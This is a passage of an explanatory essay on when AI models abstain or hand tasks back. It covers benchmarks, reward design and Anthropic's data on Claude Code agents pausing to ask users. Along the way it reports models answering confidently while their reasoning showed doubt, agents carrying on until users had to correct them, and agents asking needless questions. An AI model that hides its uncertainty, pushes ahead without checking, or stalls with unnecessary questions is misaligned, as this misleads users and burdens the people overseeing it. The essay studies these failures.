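Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose any. Suppose two models know 70 of 100 answers. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76, with 24 wrong answers. If each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of 0.1, the total penalty is 3 for the model that abstains and 24 for the model that guesses.

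Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they think a few extra tests for false statements cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, for example, guessing would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence. This is Chow's threshold when declining to answer counts one-tenth as much as an error.

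They also argue that some errors arise before any such test, when a model first learns from a large collection of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. As an illustration, they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theory gives a good reason to expect guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from how benchmarks score them.

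### Tests with unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest test of abstention up to 2025. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively, and tests 20 models on them. Some questions rest on a false premise and others have no known answer. Many lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give a dog. For mathematics and science, it uses answerable problems with the information before the final question deleted.

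Larger models in the same family abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. In two pairs of models that differed mainly in this training, the reasoning version abstained 24% less on average when it should have. Letting one of these reasoning models reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. In another family of models, abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits the argument about incentives.

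The reasoning text often expressed doubt that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. For a user who reads only the answer, this is a silent failure, even though the model had some evidence of the fault.

Instructing the models to abstain in such situations helped and caused few additional needless abstentions. This suggests that in some failures the model was uncertain but answered anyway. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in the results are unreliable. The tested models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date.

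### The newest models

Results for models from 2026 come from a narrower test. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 194 multiple-choice questions, each based on a finding in Arctic research. Every question offered four answers and the option to abstain, and came in two versions. One version had one right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered each version three times.

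The table shows five of them. The last column is an estimate from the accuracy and abstention rates that Wilcox and colleagues report.

| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed | Share of answers that were right, when the right one was offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
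| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 60% |

Two OpenAI models are at opposite ends of the table, so how readily a model abstains seems to depend more on how its developers train it than on a general limit of the technology.

The benchmark counts every abstention in the first column as a mistake. This is too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain. Per 100 questions that offered a right answer, Astra made about three errors and abstained 63 times, which is equivalent to about nine errors if each abstention counts as 0.1 of an error. Sol made about 42 errors and almost never abstained. Sol would do better only if an abstention counted as more than about 0.6 of an error.

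Removing the right answer is a stricter test. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. When the right option was available, Astra answered 37% of the questions, nearly always correctly. If it had known those answers, it should have noticed when they were missing, but it still chose a wrong option on 26% of the questions after the right option was removed. It may have been picking the most plausible option rather than checking each one against what it knew.

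Some of the options marked wrong may also have been defensible, since no Arctic specialist reviewed the questions. The models had an explicit option to abstain, which users rarely provide.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions that combine text and images, and separated two kinds of mistake. Under-abstention is confidently answering a question that can't be answered, and over-abstention is withholding correct answers too often. These correspond to a sensor monitor's missed faults and false alarms. A single accuracy score can hide which mistake a model is prone to.

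### Training a model to stop

If models learn to guess because of how they are rewarded, changing the rewards might teach them to stop. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value *c* for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". An attempt with success probability *p* earns *p* on average, so it earns more than the fallback only when *p* > *c*. This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *d*.

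Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach models when to hand a task back. A model that rarely succeeds at first earns more reward from the fallback and soon chooses it almost every time. It then makes so few attempts that training has almost no successes to reinforce. One model trained this way on Minesweeper never won or lost a game. Arora and colleagues changed the training objective so that the pressure to succeed does not fade when successes become rare.

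On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (*c* = 0.8) cut a small language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The problems it handed back were therefore mostly ones it would not have solved anyway.

The model still answered more often than Chow's rule, strictly applied, would allow. Its success rate was at most about 18%, so no more than two thirds of its answers were right. A model that answered only when it was more than 80% confident should be right at least 80% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the altered objective, which keeps some attempts at hard problems worthwhile.

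In Minesweeper, where each move is irreversible, rewarding models that avoided mines but did not finish the board raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Without that reward, errors clustered late in the game, when a model running out of turns lost nothing by guessing. The model trained on mathematics also abstained better on AbstentionBench in its more cautious settings, so some of the caution carried over to other subjects. But the language models had at most about four billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks.

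### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent is a model with tools for actions such as editing files or sending messages. An agent that stops to ask a question takes the initiative in the same sense as an autopilot that disconnects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares such stops with interruptions by users in about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

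The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the task. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The commonest reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
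| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of the agent's stops look like self-diagnosis. Offering a choice of approaches concerns the user's preferences, and a missing password would stop any program. Asking the user to clarify a vague request comes closer, because the agent has to recognise that it lacks information. The largest group of interruptions is more worrying, since it includes cases where the user had to correct the agent for carrying on without asking. Claude sorted the reasons into groups, so the percentages also depend on a model's judgment.

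Anthropic suggests that the agent shows some calibration by asking more questions on hard tasks, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features can also prompt it to stop. Harder tasks contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would stop more often during them.

An agent's stop rate does not measure how well it chooses when to stop. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, 100 of which would go wrong without help, and it stops in 150. If it stops at random, it catches about 15 of the 100 faults and leaves about 85 for the user to notice. If it chooses its stops well, it might catch 80 and leave 20, with the same stop rate of 15%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to let the agent continue after a random sample of its intended stops, in a setting where mistakes do no harm, and also check a sample of the turns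 in which it did not stop.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not report how many errors experienced users missed. An experienced user who no longer approves each step depends more on the agent to stop at the right moment.

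### What a machine owes the person who takes over

Engineers who write requirements for robots have dealt with some of these problems for longer. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers. Several apply directly to a machine that hands back a task:

- A decision aid must notify the operator when a problem is beyond its capability, according to a NASA standard.
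- A robot that exceeds its safety threshold must take protective action or ask the operator to take control safely, according to the same standard.
- An early warning of failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust, according to a design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration.
- If the transfer to the human fails, a robot with degraded performance must take measures to remain in a safe state and alert the operator.

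Mavridou and colleagues add that, for an effective handover, the robot should report an error's type and severity. The message on Air France 447's fault display did not meet that standard, and neither does a language model that responds only with "I don't know".

Few of the requirements deal with these moments. Only three of the 361 concern the limits of a decision aid. In a second collection of 448 requirements from other sources, none did, and only one concerned recovery from failure. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap. The counts don't show how well any particular robot handles a failure, since one strict requirement can be more effective than ten vague ones, but they suggest that engineers who copy from existing documents will find little about handover.

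Software agents must also stay safe if the transfer fails. An agent that has only been reading files can usually wait overnight for an answer without harm. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and the user may have gone home. One fallback that Arora and colleagues mention is to restore the database to its earlier state, which serves the same purpose as a controlled stop in a car. This works only for actions the agent can reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent in doubt about such an action has to ask before taking it, and do nothing if nobody replies.
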